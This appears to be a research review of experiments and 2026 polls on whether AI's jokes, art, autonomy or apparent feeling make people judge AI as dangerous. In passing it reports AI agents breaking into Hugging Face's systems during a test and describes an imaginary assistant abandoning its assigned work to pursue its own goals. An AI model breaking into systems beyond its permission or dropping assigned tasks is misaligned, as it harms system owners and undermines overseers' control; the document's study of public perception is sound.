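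Zhang and colleagues tested the role of threat in a separate experiment with 120 people. Each participant looked at 40 pairs of paintings, one labeled as the work of a company's employees and the other as the work of an AI, and chose the better one. One group had read that the company might buy the AI to help its artists, and the other that it might buy the AI to replace them. The group that read about replacement chose the AI paintings much less often, both as the painting they preferred (d = 1.26) and as the more creative one (d = 1.04).

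This result supports the idea that feeling threatened can make people dislike AI art, which would help explain the negative correlation in Malecki and colleagues' data. However, the experiment may overstate the effect. The second group had also read that the company would consider cutting artists' jobs if the AI did well, so some participants may have voted against the AI to protect the artists, whatever they thought of the paintings. In addition, the threat was to employment, and participants had no reason to think the AI could hurt anyone.

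The bias seems to depend on the kind of work. When the same team asked 102 people to rate the novelty and usefulness of ideas for using new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin, the AI label made no significant difference.

### Feeling funnier than the machine

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) found, in a series of experiments with 6,801 participants, that jokes attributed to AI made people more confident in their own ability, which suggests that the jokes did not make AI seem formidable. In one experiment, 400 people read a weak joke about an antidepressant with a depressing job. Participants were more confident that they could write a better joke if they thought the writer was an AI rather than another survey taker (3.71 against 3.24 out of 7, d = 0.27). They also thought the AI had less of a sense of humor (d = 0.40),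 though an AI had written the joke in both cases.

The effect on confidence also appeared with other creative work, with a d of 0.56 for a drawing, 0.49 for a poem (really by Robert Frost), 0.67 for a short story and 0.45 for a cartoon caption. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of the others. In the cartoon experiment, participants who had seen a caption labeled as AI work rated their own captions as funnier, but three raters who did not know which label each person had seen found no difference in how funny the captions were.

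Reich and Teeny explain the effect as a downward comparison, in which people assume AI is worse than a human at creative work and so feel better about their own ability. The label did not affect confidence when the text was a factual paragraph about rain, which participants thought AI and humans wrote equally well. People can therefore have a low opinion of AI's creativity but not of its other abilities. But different participants judged the story and the factual paragraph, so the experiment cannot show whether reading a bad story lowers someone's opinion of an AI's grasp of facts.

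The quality of the joke mattered much more than whether it was labeled as written by an AI or a human. In another experiment, 802 people saw a cartoon of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat. Some saw the weak caption "Back up, cat", and others saw the better caption "I have 9 lives. You have 6 bullets. Do the math, mouse." The better caption raised ratings of the writer's ability to be funny from 3.35 to 5.13 (d = 1.08), by about the same amount for AI and human writers. Reich and Teeny did not ask whether the better caption also made the AI seem more threatening.

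The results are evidence against the idea that people find AI jokes intimidating. They do not refute the danger claim, because someone who feels funnier than a machine may still be afraid of it.

### Why the results differ

The video experiment and Malecki and colleagues' picture experiment disagree only about identity threat, where the effect was a d of about 0.5 for the video and almost exactly zero for the picture. Neither found a reliable effect on realistic threat. The AI label clearly raised negative emotions in the video study, but Malecki and colleagues did not measure those emotions.

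Part of that gap may be chance. An experiment with 138 people in two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect's d is about 0.5 or more. Malecki and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect a d of about 0.3. When a small study does find an effect, it often overestimates it, because only an unusually large difference is statistically significant in a small sample. Gabbiadini and colleagues also tested five outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. A small true effect, with a d between 0.1 and 0.2, would fit within the margins of error of both experiments.

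The threat scale is a less likely explanation. Both teams adapted Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues' questions about robots, with five items for each kind of threat. The ChatGPT preprint may have differed more, since it describes a threat from the chatbot itself. Reading a chatbot's writing might well change people's views of that chatbot without changing their views of AI in general.

The tasks participants did just before answering could matter more. In the video study, they had just reported how they felt about an AI having made the video. In the picture study, they had rated the picture's beauty and meaning, then answered questions about careers in art and about AI as an artist. The video task prompts people to think of AI as something to have feelings about, while the picture tasks direct their attention to art.

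An experiment that compares only an AI label with a human label cannot show whether the AI label raised a score or the human label lowered it. Malecki and colleagues added a group that saw no picture to solve this problem. People who saw the human label were more positive about careers in art than people who saw no picture (d = 0.35), while people who saw the AI label did not differ reliably from either group. The clearer effect was that apparently human art encouraged people about artistic careers, but without the third group, a reader might have suspected that AI art discouraged them.

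AI's creative skill may have been more shocking in early 2023. *Who fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?*, which developed a questionnaire on fear of generative AI, found that people who used it more and knew it better were less afraid. But the date cannot fully explain the results, because the video study, the most recent of these experiments, still found an effect on identity threat. Novelty could still have played a part in that study, since its participants had little experience of AI and realistic AI video was newer than AI pictures. However, Malecki and colleagues found similar results among people who had and had not come across AI art before.

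### What a single exposure leaves out

All of these experiments measured reactions to a brief encounter. Someone who spends months joking with a chatbot might see AI very differently from someone who looks at one picture, and the difference could go in either direction. Repeated exposure might make AI's abilities seem ordinary, or it might give people enough evidence to change a general belief, which Malecki and colleagues think a single artwork is unlikely to do.

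Another problem is that participants already knew AI could make art. The 150 social media users Reich and Teeny surveyed estimated on average that AI had made 42% of the visual art and 29% of the humor they saw on social media. If news of AI art had frightened people in 2022, one more picture would add little to their fear, and an experiment could find no effect even though creative skill had shaped their views. In Malecki and colleagues' study, people who saw no picture already scored above the middle of the scale for realistic threat. That might reflect earlier encounters with AI art, or it might have nothing to do with art.

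### Identity threat is not fear of catastrophe

The clearest evidence that creative work makes AI seem threatening is about identity threat. One question in the video study was whether advances in AI "are threatening human uniqueness". Someone can agree with that without believing AI could cause a catastrophe.

The realistic threat scores do not measure that belief on its own either. The sample question in both the video and picture studies is about job losses, and the ChatGPT preprint listed safety alongside jobs, resources and inequality.

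The video study's questionnaire on general attitudes included the statement "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". Participants answered it before they saw the video, so their answers cannot show whether the video changed their minds. None of these experiments varied how good an AI's jokes or art were and then asked what harm it could do. Reich and Teeny varied the quality of the jokes but asked about the writer's humor and participants' own confidence. Gabbiadini and colleagues asked about threat, but their AI videos differed in quality only in whether the ball went through the hoop in a physically possible way.

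## Experiments that describe an AI as autonomous, feeling or intelligent

Other researchers tell people directly what an AI can do, instead of showing them its painting or joke and leaving them to work out what that implies about AI in general. They give different people different versions of a vignette, a short description of the AI, and then ask them how harmful or dangerous AI is.

These experiments are the strongest evidence against the danger claim. In the most thorough set, people saw AI as slightly more harmful after reading that an AI acted on its own. Reading that it could feel had a less consistent effect. However, the descriptions used "acting on its own" to mean something different from what evaluators measure, and none mentioned jokes or art.

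### An assistant named Corion

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an imaginary assistant named Corion to 2,702 American adults in four experiments. All participants read that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. The researchers varied its autonomy (capacity to govern itself) and its sentience (capacity to sense and feel). They based the descriptions partly on pilot studies with another 374 people, who associated autonomy with independence, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness.

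Each version included an example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the room cooled, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and remained content long afterwards, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

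Participants then read about Corion's day at work, when its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards they used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate three statements about harm, including one that robots and AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people". Three more statements measured support for bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. All six statements were about AI in general, not Corion.

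One experiment varied only autonomy and another only sentience. The last two described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, so the researchers could measure the effect of each trait while specifying whether Corion had the other. In the final experiment, they also removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case people's existing ideas about those words were affecting the results.

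| Traits varied | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | Raised it (d = 0.28) | – | No reliable change |
| Sentience only | 256 | – | Raised it (d = 0.32) | Sentience raised it (d = 0.30) |
| Both, with labels | 741 | Raised it (d ≈ 0.24) | No reliable change | Sentience lowered it slightly |
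| Both, without labels | 1,451 | Raised it (d ≈ 0.11) | No reliable change | No reliable change |

For the crossed experiments, Pauketat and colleagues reported effects as partial eta squared (η²). This is the share of the variation in people's answers that one trait accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to the other trait. For autonomy and perceived harm it was .01 with the labels and .003 without them, or about 1% and 0.3% of the variation. When the groups are about the same size, the approximate value of d is:

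d ≈ 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²))

An η² of .003 gives a d of about 0.11. The .01 is rounded from about .014, which gives a d of 0.24.

Describing an AI as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy. The effect was smallest in the largest experiment, where it barely reached statistical significance (d = 0.11, p = 0.043). With an effect that small, a random participant who read about an autonomous Corion would see AI as more harmful than a random participant who read about a non-autonomous one only about 53% of the time.

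The difference between the effects of autonomy and sentience is also smaller than it looks. When the researchers varied sentience alone, it had about as large an effect as autonomy. In the largest experiment, perceived harm did not differ reliably between any two of the four groups, including those who read about an independent but unfeeling Corion and those who read about a feeling but dependent one. The results do support the narrower conclusion that sentience adds little to perceived harm when people already know how independent an AI is.

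Describing an AI as autonomous never raised support for bans. This is surprising, because people who saw AI as more harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 across the experiments. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a description of a single AI may do little to change people's views on policy. The questions may also have been a poor match for the description, since a ban on AI-enhanced humans would not apply to an assistant that turns itself on.

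### From apparent feeling to apparent independence

When the researchers varied sentience alone, the description did not say whether Corion was autonomous. Participants seem to have judged its autonomy by its sentience. Those who read that Corion could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it could not.

By a rough calculation, the assumption that Corion was independent could account for about half of the rise in perceived harm among people who read that it was sentient. In the experiment on autonomy alone, the description raised perceived autonomy by 63 points and perceived harm by about 0.48 points on the seven-point scale. If perceived harm rises in proportion to perceived autonomy, a 37-point increase in autonomy would add about 0.28 points of harm (0.48 × 37/63). Reading that Corion was sentient raised perceived harm by about 0.52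 points. The margins of error are wide, and the autonomy description also made Corion seem more sentient, so the true share could be quite different.

Participants had less to assume in the crossed experiments. Describing an AI as sentient still raised its perceived autonomy, but only about a seventh as much as describing it as autonomous did. By the same reasoning, the indirect effect of sentience on perceived harm would have been a d of 0.03 or less, too small for even the largest of these experiments to detect, which would explain why the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. An exploratory analysis of the final experiment also linked the descriptions to perceived harm through perceived autonomy, though this kind of analysis cannot establish which belief caused which.

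Pauketat and colleagues suggest that timing may also explain the result, because they ran the first crossed experiment after the release of ChatGPT, when people were reading different news about AI. They also wondered whether the explicit labels had clashed with people's idea that sentient beings are autonomous, but removing the labels did not bring the effect back.

If the indirect route is real, a humanlike skill could frighten people without any direct link between humanlikeness and danger. Suppose a chatbot writes a moving poem about being lonely. A reader may conclude that it feels lonely, then that it wants company, and then that it might act on its own to get some, which would make it seem threatening. Pauketat and colleagues think that a chatbot that uses personal pronouns and expresses empathy could seem more sentient, but they did not test this or the effect of poems or jokes. The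 effect would weaken with each step that some readers don't take. A reader who knew that the chatbot could do nothing until someone typed a message might not conclude that it could act on its own.

### Independence and obedience

The autonomous Corion chose its own goals and abandoned its assigned work. This is different from agentic capability, since a model can complete a long task without choosing a goal of its own, and the description did not show Corion doing anything harder than reading. The experiments therefore suggest that people worry about machines that set their own goals. That worry is closer to evaluators' concern about models undermining human control than to what a time horizon measures.

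Złotowski and colleagues showed participants in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They described the robots to some people as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands, so the experiment combined independence with disobedience. People who were told the robots were autonomous perceived more realistic and identity threat, had more negative attitudes toward robots in general, and were more opposed to robotics research. In the researchers' statistical model, both kinds of threat helped explain these attitudes, and realistic threat was often more important.

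This opposition to research contrasts with the Corion results, where autonomy did not affect support for bans. Watching robots that can refuse orders may alarm people more than reading about an assistant that is interested in the weather. But the robots were both independent and able to disobey, so the experiment cannot show which trait people objected to.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) reports a German survey of 891 people on how threatening they found AI in medicine, lending and hiring. The questions distinguished between AI that recognizes something, predicts something, recommends an action or makes the decision itself, but did not cover AI that disobeys people. In medicine, respondents saw little threat in an AI that identified an illness, predicted its course or recommended a therapy. They were more apprehensive about an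 AI that chose the treatment on its own. Overall, they found AI in medicine less threatening than AI that screened applicants for jobs or loans.

In this survey, the AI that chooses a treatment does the job people gave it, but without a human making the final decision. People's concern about autonomy therefore does not seem to depend on science-fiction scenarios of machines rebelling. However, respondents judged the threat to a patient or an applicant, which gives little evidence of how they would judge the risk of a catastrophe.

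### Robots that look human

Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied how human a robot looked and what people heard about its ability. They recruited 311 Americans to watch a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with one of two robots: the Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that its engineer built as a copy of himself, or NAO, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. The interview had two versions. The robot said either that it could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems, or that it could do these things better than humans. In each version, both robots spoke the same words in the same recorded voice.

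In a pilot study with 85 people, participants rated the Geminoid as more humanlike than NAO (5.10 against 4.05 out of 7) but about equally capable. Any difference in how threatening the two robots seemed in the main study was therefore unlikely to come from one looking more capable.

When the robots claimed to outperform humans, participants who saw the android perceived more threat from robots in general than those who saw NAO, and were less supportive of robotics research. When the robots made no such claim, perceived threat did not differ significantly between the two groups. Human looks therefore increased threat only in combination with superior ability, perhaps because a robot that both looks human and outperforms humans seems more like a competitor.

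This result is evidence against the simplest version of the danger claim, that anything humanlike is frightening. Humanlikeness might still make a capable machine more frightening. The interview covered abilities such as tennis and chess, and the humanlike feature was a face, so the study did not test whether a sense of humor would have the same effect.

### Unease is not a judgment of danger

Humanlike robots can also make people uneasy. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but suddenly find them repellent when they are almost human. This dip in liking is called the "uncanny valley". The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in 2012 that humanlike machines are unsettling because people perceive them as able to feel.

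In two online experiments with 335 and 536 people, Grundke found that mind-reading robots gave people an eerie feeling. People were less averse to robots that could read emotions, an ability they know from dealing with one another.

People can feel uneasy about something they know is harmless, such as a lifelike doll. The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents would probably not have seemed creepy to anyone, since it had no face, voice or personality. Gray and Wegner's argument supports a link between perceived experience and unease, but it is not evidence about whether people think a feeling machine could cause serious harm.

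Eeriness and perceived threat may depend on different things. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment by Stein and co-workers in which people found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had a humanlike body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one. Yogeeswaran and colleagues, by contrast, found that a humanlike body affected perceived threat only if the robot outperformed humans. The studies used different machines and questions, but the contrast is a reason not to treat eeriness scores as a measure of perceived danger.

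Unease could still influence judgments of danger if people who find a robot creepy take that feeling as evidence that it is dangerous. To separate the two reactions, researchers would need to ask the same participants how eerie a machine seemed and what harm they thought it could do.

### When more intelligence means more danger

If people treat a good joke as a sign of intelligence, then how dangerous the joke makes an AI seem should depend on how they feel about intelligent machines. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) examined these feelings in nine studies with 3,895 British participants. In most of the studies, participants read about an imaginary system, OmegaAI, and rated how dangerous, moral and trustworthy it was from 1 to 7.

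The table gives the average ratings for eight of the studies. In four, separate groups read about AIs of lower and higher intelligence. In the other four, the same people rated an AI before and after reading that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent.

| What participants read about | Design | Danger (lower → higher intelligence) | Morality (lower → higher intelligence) |
|---|---|---|---|
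| Experts' forecasts about AI in general | Separate groups | 4.05 → 5.08 | 2.57 → 3.20 |
| An AI for vaccine research | Separate groups | 4.39 → 4.07 | 2.72 → 3.65 |
| An AI like ChatGPT | Before and after | 4.06 → 4.89 | 3.22 → 3.46 |
| A basic autonomous AI | Before and after | 3.92 → 4.81 | 2.68 → 3.12 |
| General intelligence | Separate groups | 4.38 → 4.39 | 2.55 → 3.49 |
| General intelligence | Before and after | 4.49 → 4.51 | 2.43 → 3.54 |
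| Ability to achieve goals | Separate groups | 4.60 → 4.49 | 2.77 → 4.03 (motivation) |
| Ability to achieve goals | Before and after | 4.68 → 4.31 | 2.76 → 4.51 (motivation) |

The forecasts about AI in general raised danger ratings the most (d = 0.70). One group read that AI would soon be far more intelligent than any human, and the other that it could never become smart in the way people are. Both texts used chatbots as an example. The first called their ability to answer new questions with complex reasoning an unprecedented breakthrough, while the second described a chatbot as "just repeating words back to us without really understanding". The group that rated AI as more dangerous had therefore read, among other things, that a chatbot's conversation shows real intelligence. This is the closest any of these studies came to linking perceived danger to a skill that people commonly take as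 a sign of intelligence, but the texts also made different predictions about the future, which may have mattered far more.

The vaccine study had a different result. Participants read that OmegaAI had either identified a promising vaccine in minutes, after scientists had spent years on the problem, or produced biological nonsense that mentioned nonexistent proteins. They judged the successful AI slightly less dangerous (d = 0.22), but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. As Myers and Everett point out, this description mixed intelligence with benefit. An evaluator might react the opposite way, since a model that understands a disease well enough to design a vaccine may also know things that would help someone make a weapon. An AI that makes up proteins would be much less useful for either purpose.

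In the last four rows, participants either compared extremes of ability or moved between them. Danger ratings hardly changed in three of these studies and fell slightly in the fourth. Participants rated even the AI with very low intelligence between 4.38 and 4.68 for danger, above the middle of the scale. They may have worried that an unintelligent machine would cause harm by mistake. If so, weak jokes might not reassure people even if they made a model seem unintelligent.

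In their studies of OmegaAI's intelligence, Myers and Everett told participants to think of it only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the AI is working towards. That is closer to agentic capability than Corion's independence is, although the description did not mention tools or long tasks. If people mainly feared agentic capability, these studies should have found a clear rise in perceived danger, but they did not.

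The ninth study used the same definition and complicates this conclusion. Participants read that OmegaAI had become superintelligent and rated how much each of its traits would change, from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase). On average, they expected its danger to rise by about 13 points and its trustworthiness by 18. Asking directly about change may have prompted people to consider consequences they overlooked when giving two separate ratings. It may also have encouraged them to expect every trait to change.

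### Why people expect smarter machines to be kinder

In every study, people expected an AI described as more intelligent to be more moral, even though the descriptions of intelligence did not mention morality. Myers and Everett separated two parts of this expectation. Moral competence is the ability to understand moral norms, predict the consequences of actions and explain judgments. Moral motivation is concern about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Participants expected a more intelligent AI to have more of both, but the increase was larger for competence. They usually still rated the more intelligent AI as less moral than an average person.

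It makes sense to expect more moral competence from a machine that reasons well, because it should be better at working out what people consider wrong. Expecting better motives is harder to justify. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Making a computer better at chess, for example, does not give it the goal of feeding the hungry. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a sufficiently rational agent would recognize moral reasons and therefore be motivated to act on them.

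The expectation matters because judging danger requires two estimates:

P(harm) = P(able to cause harm) × P(causes harm, if able)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a weak AI could cause serious harm, and a 40% chance that it would if it could. The overall risk is then 4%. They learn that a new AI is much more intelligent, and raise the chance that it could cause serious harm to 60%. If they keep the 40% estimate, the risk rises to 24%. But if they assume that the smarter AI is kinder and lower that estimate to 5%, the risk falls to 3%, and they conclude that the new AI is safer even though they correctly recognized that it is more capable.

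These numbers are invented, but a similar tradeoff could explain why intelligence had no consistent effect on perceived danger. In the ninth study, people who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller increase in danger, while expectations about moral competence made no clear difference. Changing beliefs about motives directly also had a large effect. In one study, participants read that OmegaAI had gone from very low to very high morality, and their danger ratings fell from 5.39 to 4.11. Participants who read about an equally large increase in intelligence hardly changed their ratings.

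More capable AI models often behave better, so people who assume that a smarter model is safer may be right much of the time. Myers and Everett attribute the better behavior largely to deliberate safety training. A capable model released without that training would not behave as well, and someone who judged its safety by its intelligence would miss the difference. Evaluators avoid this mistake by testing ability and behavior separately, as OpenAI did with Astra.

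The same expectation makes the effect of creative skill hard to predict. Witty conversation might make a model seem more intelligent, which could make it seem either more able to cause harm or less inclined to. These effects could cancel out in an average danger rating, as those of cleverness and likability could, even if humor strongly influenced what people believed about the model.

### What imaginary systems cannot show

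In vignette experiments, researchers tell participants what to believe about the AI. Myers and Everett even asked some participants to suppose that the experts' assessments of OmegaAI were entirely correct. Outside an experiment, people have to judge for themselves how intelligent or independent a machine is, and they may well do so by its jokes or conversation. The danger claim is partly about how people make that judgment. The finding that people fear autonomous machines is therefore compatible with their judging autonomy by humanlike signs.

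Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that people can more easily imagine a machine that acts without feeling, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, than one that feels but cannot act independently. Participants who could not picture such a Corion may have ignored part of its description. The story about Corion's unfair boss could also have affected the results. It invited sympathy just before the questions about harm, and people may feel more sympathy for a Corion that can suffer.

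Researchers can make such experiments more realistic by letting people use an actual AI. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited visitors at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Participants read that a chatbot named Jackie was either a program without any mind or emotion, or a companion with a deep mind and emotions. Both groups then talked to the same chatbot for 15 minutes. Reading that Jackie had a mind made people somewhat less skeptical that they could feel in step with it, but no less skeptical that the relationship could inspire or improve them. Banks and Li did not ask about danger, but researchers could add that question to this procedure.

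None of the studies here compares a creative demonstration with an agentic one, and comparing results across studies cannot replace such a test. In the basketball video experiment by Gabbiadini and colleagues, the AI label had an unreliable effect on realistic threat (d ≈ 0.2). That effect falls within the range of autonomy's effects on perceived harm, but the two sets of experiments used different questions and very different tasks.

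A direct test would vary creative and agentic skill independently, as Pauketat and colleagues did with autonomy and sentience. Each participant would see a model tell good or bad jokes and complete or fail a long task on its own, then estimate how likely the model was to cause a specific harm. The experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as autonomy's in the largest Corion experiment. If the effects of humor and agentic skill differed by a d of only 0.1, it would need more than 6,000 people to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

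## What polls and public reactions show

Pollsters ask about the AI that people know from the news and their own phones, rather than the imaginary machines in the vignette experiments, and they try to question a representative sample of a country. Polls can show how common a fear is and whether it is growing, but they are weaker evidence on the danger claim because they don't record what caused the fear.

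### Misuse, loss of control and jobs

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 52% of American adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Many people fear both. In the same poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

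In an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. Respondents could call both goals very important, so the poll may not show much about whether they worry more about losing control or losing jobs. Quinnipiac got a clearer ranking by making people choose.

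Only one of these American polls named a dangerous capability. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems, and 65% feared significant job losses. The hacking answer could reflect concern about misuse or loss of control, because some respondents may have pictured a criminal with a chatbot, and others the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

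Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June, 71% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) expected fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65% of about 2,000 adults expected a decrease. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten expected one, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

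More Americans expect AI to hurt employment than worry about losing their own work to it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. In the June and July survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. In the February and March survey, 29% worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Since 30% were not working, that is about 41% of those with a job (29/70).

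More familiar harms worry even more people. When the Office for National Statistics (2026) asked people in Britain in June how AI could affect them badly, 81% chose difficulty in telling whether news or information is fake, 77% chose the use of their data without consent, and 63% chose a greater chance of cybercrime. In a YouGov poll about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

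Fake news is the one common fear in which humanlike creative skill clearly matters, because an AI that writes clumsily and draws people with six fingers would deceive few readers. But this is a worry about how people will use the AI's skill. Someone can have it without thinking that the AI has a mind or could do anything more dangerous than make fakes.

### Creativity, relationships and what is human

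Fears about creativity are also common, but they are mostly about what will happen to people. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on the creative arts over the next ten years, and 22% expected a positive one. Among those under 30, 53% expected harm, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Fewer people worried about the arts than about jobs in the summer survey, or about privacy (69%).

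In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, 53% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% said it would make them better. Asked about forming meaningful relationships, 50% said AI would make people worse at it and 5% said better. Elon University's *Poll: Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* asked about 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence, and more people expected harm than benefit for every one.

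These questions don't test whether creative skill makes a machine seem dangerous. A teacher who thinks AI's stories are dreadful could still give any of these answers because she expects her students to stop writing their own. Her fear would come from how easy the AI is to use, and better stories might not change it.

In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". This is the poll item closest to identity threat, and it sounds like the threat Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured with robots. Yet 66% also agreed that AI would let humanity push beyond its current limits, so some people may welcome a change that also blurs the line between human and nonhuman. Others may have been thinking of fake videos when they agreed with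 the first statement.

People seem much less troubled by the idea of a machine with feelings. The suffering of AI systems ranked clearly last among the 16 concerns that Clearer Thinking compared. But that is concern for the machine, and someone who doesn't worry about AI suffering could still be afraid of a machine that seemed to feel.

The table sorts the main American results into four kinds of fear.

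| Kind of fear | What people answered | Share | Pollster and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | More concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents | 52% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Misuse or loss of control | High risk of AI leading to hacking | 73% | ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 |
| Loss of control | More concerned about autonomous agents than about humans using AI to do harm | 33% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
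| Loss of control | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Jobs | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71% | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| Jobs | Negative effect on employment | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Creativity or connection | Negative effect on the creative arts | 43% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
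| Creativity or connection | AI will worsen people's ability to form relationships | 50% | Pew, June 2025 |

Comparisons are safest within a single poll, where the same people answered similar questions. Within single polls, people worry more about misuse than about loss of control, and slightly more about hacking than about jobs. Annenberg's figures show more concern about jobs than about the arts, though it asked about them in different months. No poll has asked about all four fears in one question.

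### How wording changes the size of a fear

Fear of human extinction can look rare or widespread, depending on how pollsters ask. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival. Half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs and society. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% said they were concerned when asked directly whether AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. The two polls took place at different times, but much of the gap probably exists because people agree with a worry that a pollster suggests more readily than they raise it themselves.

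"Concerned" is also a weak word. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred could sensibly be somewhat concerned, because the loss would be so great, and someone who puts it at one in two might use the same words. A Politico poll from September 2026 asked about probability instead, and about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Tangermann, 2026, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*). That is a stronger statement than being concerned, although "moderate" is also open to interpretation.

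The results do not always fit together logically. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that some technology will. Yet 41% were concerned when YouGov asked about technology, while 73% were concerned when Quinnipiac asked about AI. The polls' different dates and wording may each explain part of the gap. A machine could "threaten" human survival without ending it, and the word "AI" may bring to mind disasters that "technology" does not.

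### The public and the experts

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and found that the public was more worried about AI than the experts were. If weak jokes and clumsy conversation reassured ordinary people, the opposite might be true, since specialists know what the models can do. In the comparison, published in April 2025, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 11% of the public and 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned.

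The groups also disagreed about particular harms. Among the public, 64% thought there would likely be fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. Some 57% of the public and 37% of the experts were seriously concerned about people becoming less connected to each other.

This is evidence that the public is not complacent, but it does not compare the public with evaluators. Pew found its experts through AI conferences, and most people who present research there do not test whether models can help with weapons or hacking. The experts may also have been more hopeful because they work on AI and benefit from it. The question was also about daily life, and a person can be excited about AI in daily life while fearing a rare catastrophe.

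Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, written during the alarm of September 2026, describes the opposite gap, with the specialist more frightened than the ordinary user. It contrasts an average manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager uses AI for searches and emails, finds it "sometimes delightful, other times unimpressive", and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches the models improve all day and worries that they could destroy humanity. Both accounts can be right, because Pew surveyed a broad group of experts in 2024 and Axios was describing people inside a leading company two years later.

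The manager in this sketch is unimpressed by the chatbot but still worries that AI might threaten his job. Many real people also seem to think AI is dangerous but not very useful. In the ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, only 20% thought AI would increase productivity. If 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 80% did not expect higher productivity, at least 53% must have held both views (73 + 80 − 100). Those people did not need to find AI helpful to find it dangerous. They may still have thought it was clever, just not useful as an assistant.

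### Which ability makes AI dangerous?

None of these pollsters asked people which of an AI's abilities makes it dangerous. They asked about outcomes, such as lost jobs or human extinction, and about whom people trust to prevent them. In September 2026, for example, YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. Its poll two weeks later mentioned an ability, hacking, but asked how confident people were that AI companies could stop others from using their models to hack confidential data.

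The poll doesn't show why 73% of people see a high risk of AI hacking, so the danger claim could be true of nearly everyone in that group or of nobody. One person might have read about the break-in at Hugging Face, and so be judging danger by a dangerous capability. Another might never have heard of the break-in, but have spent an evening joking with a chatbot and concluded that anything so quick-witted could talk or trick its way into a bank. That person is judging by a folk marker, yet both would give the same answer in the poll.

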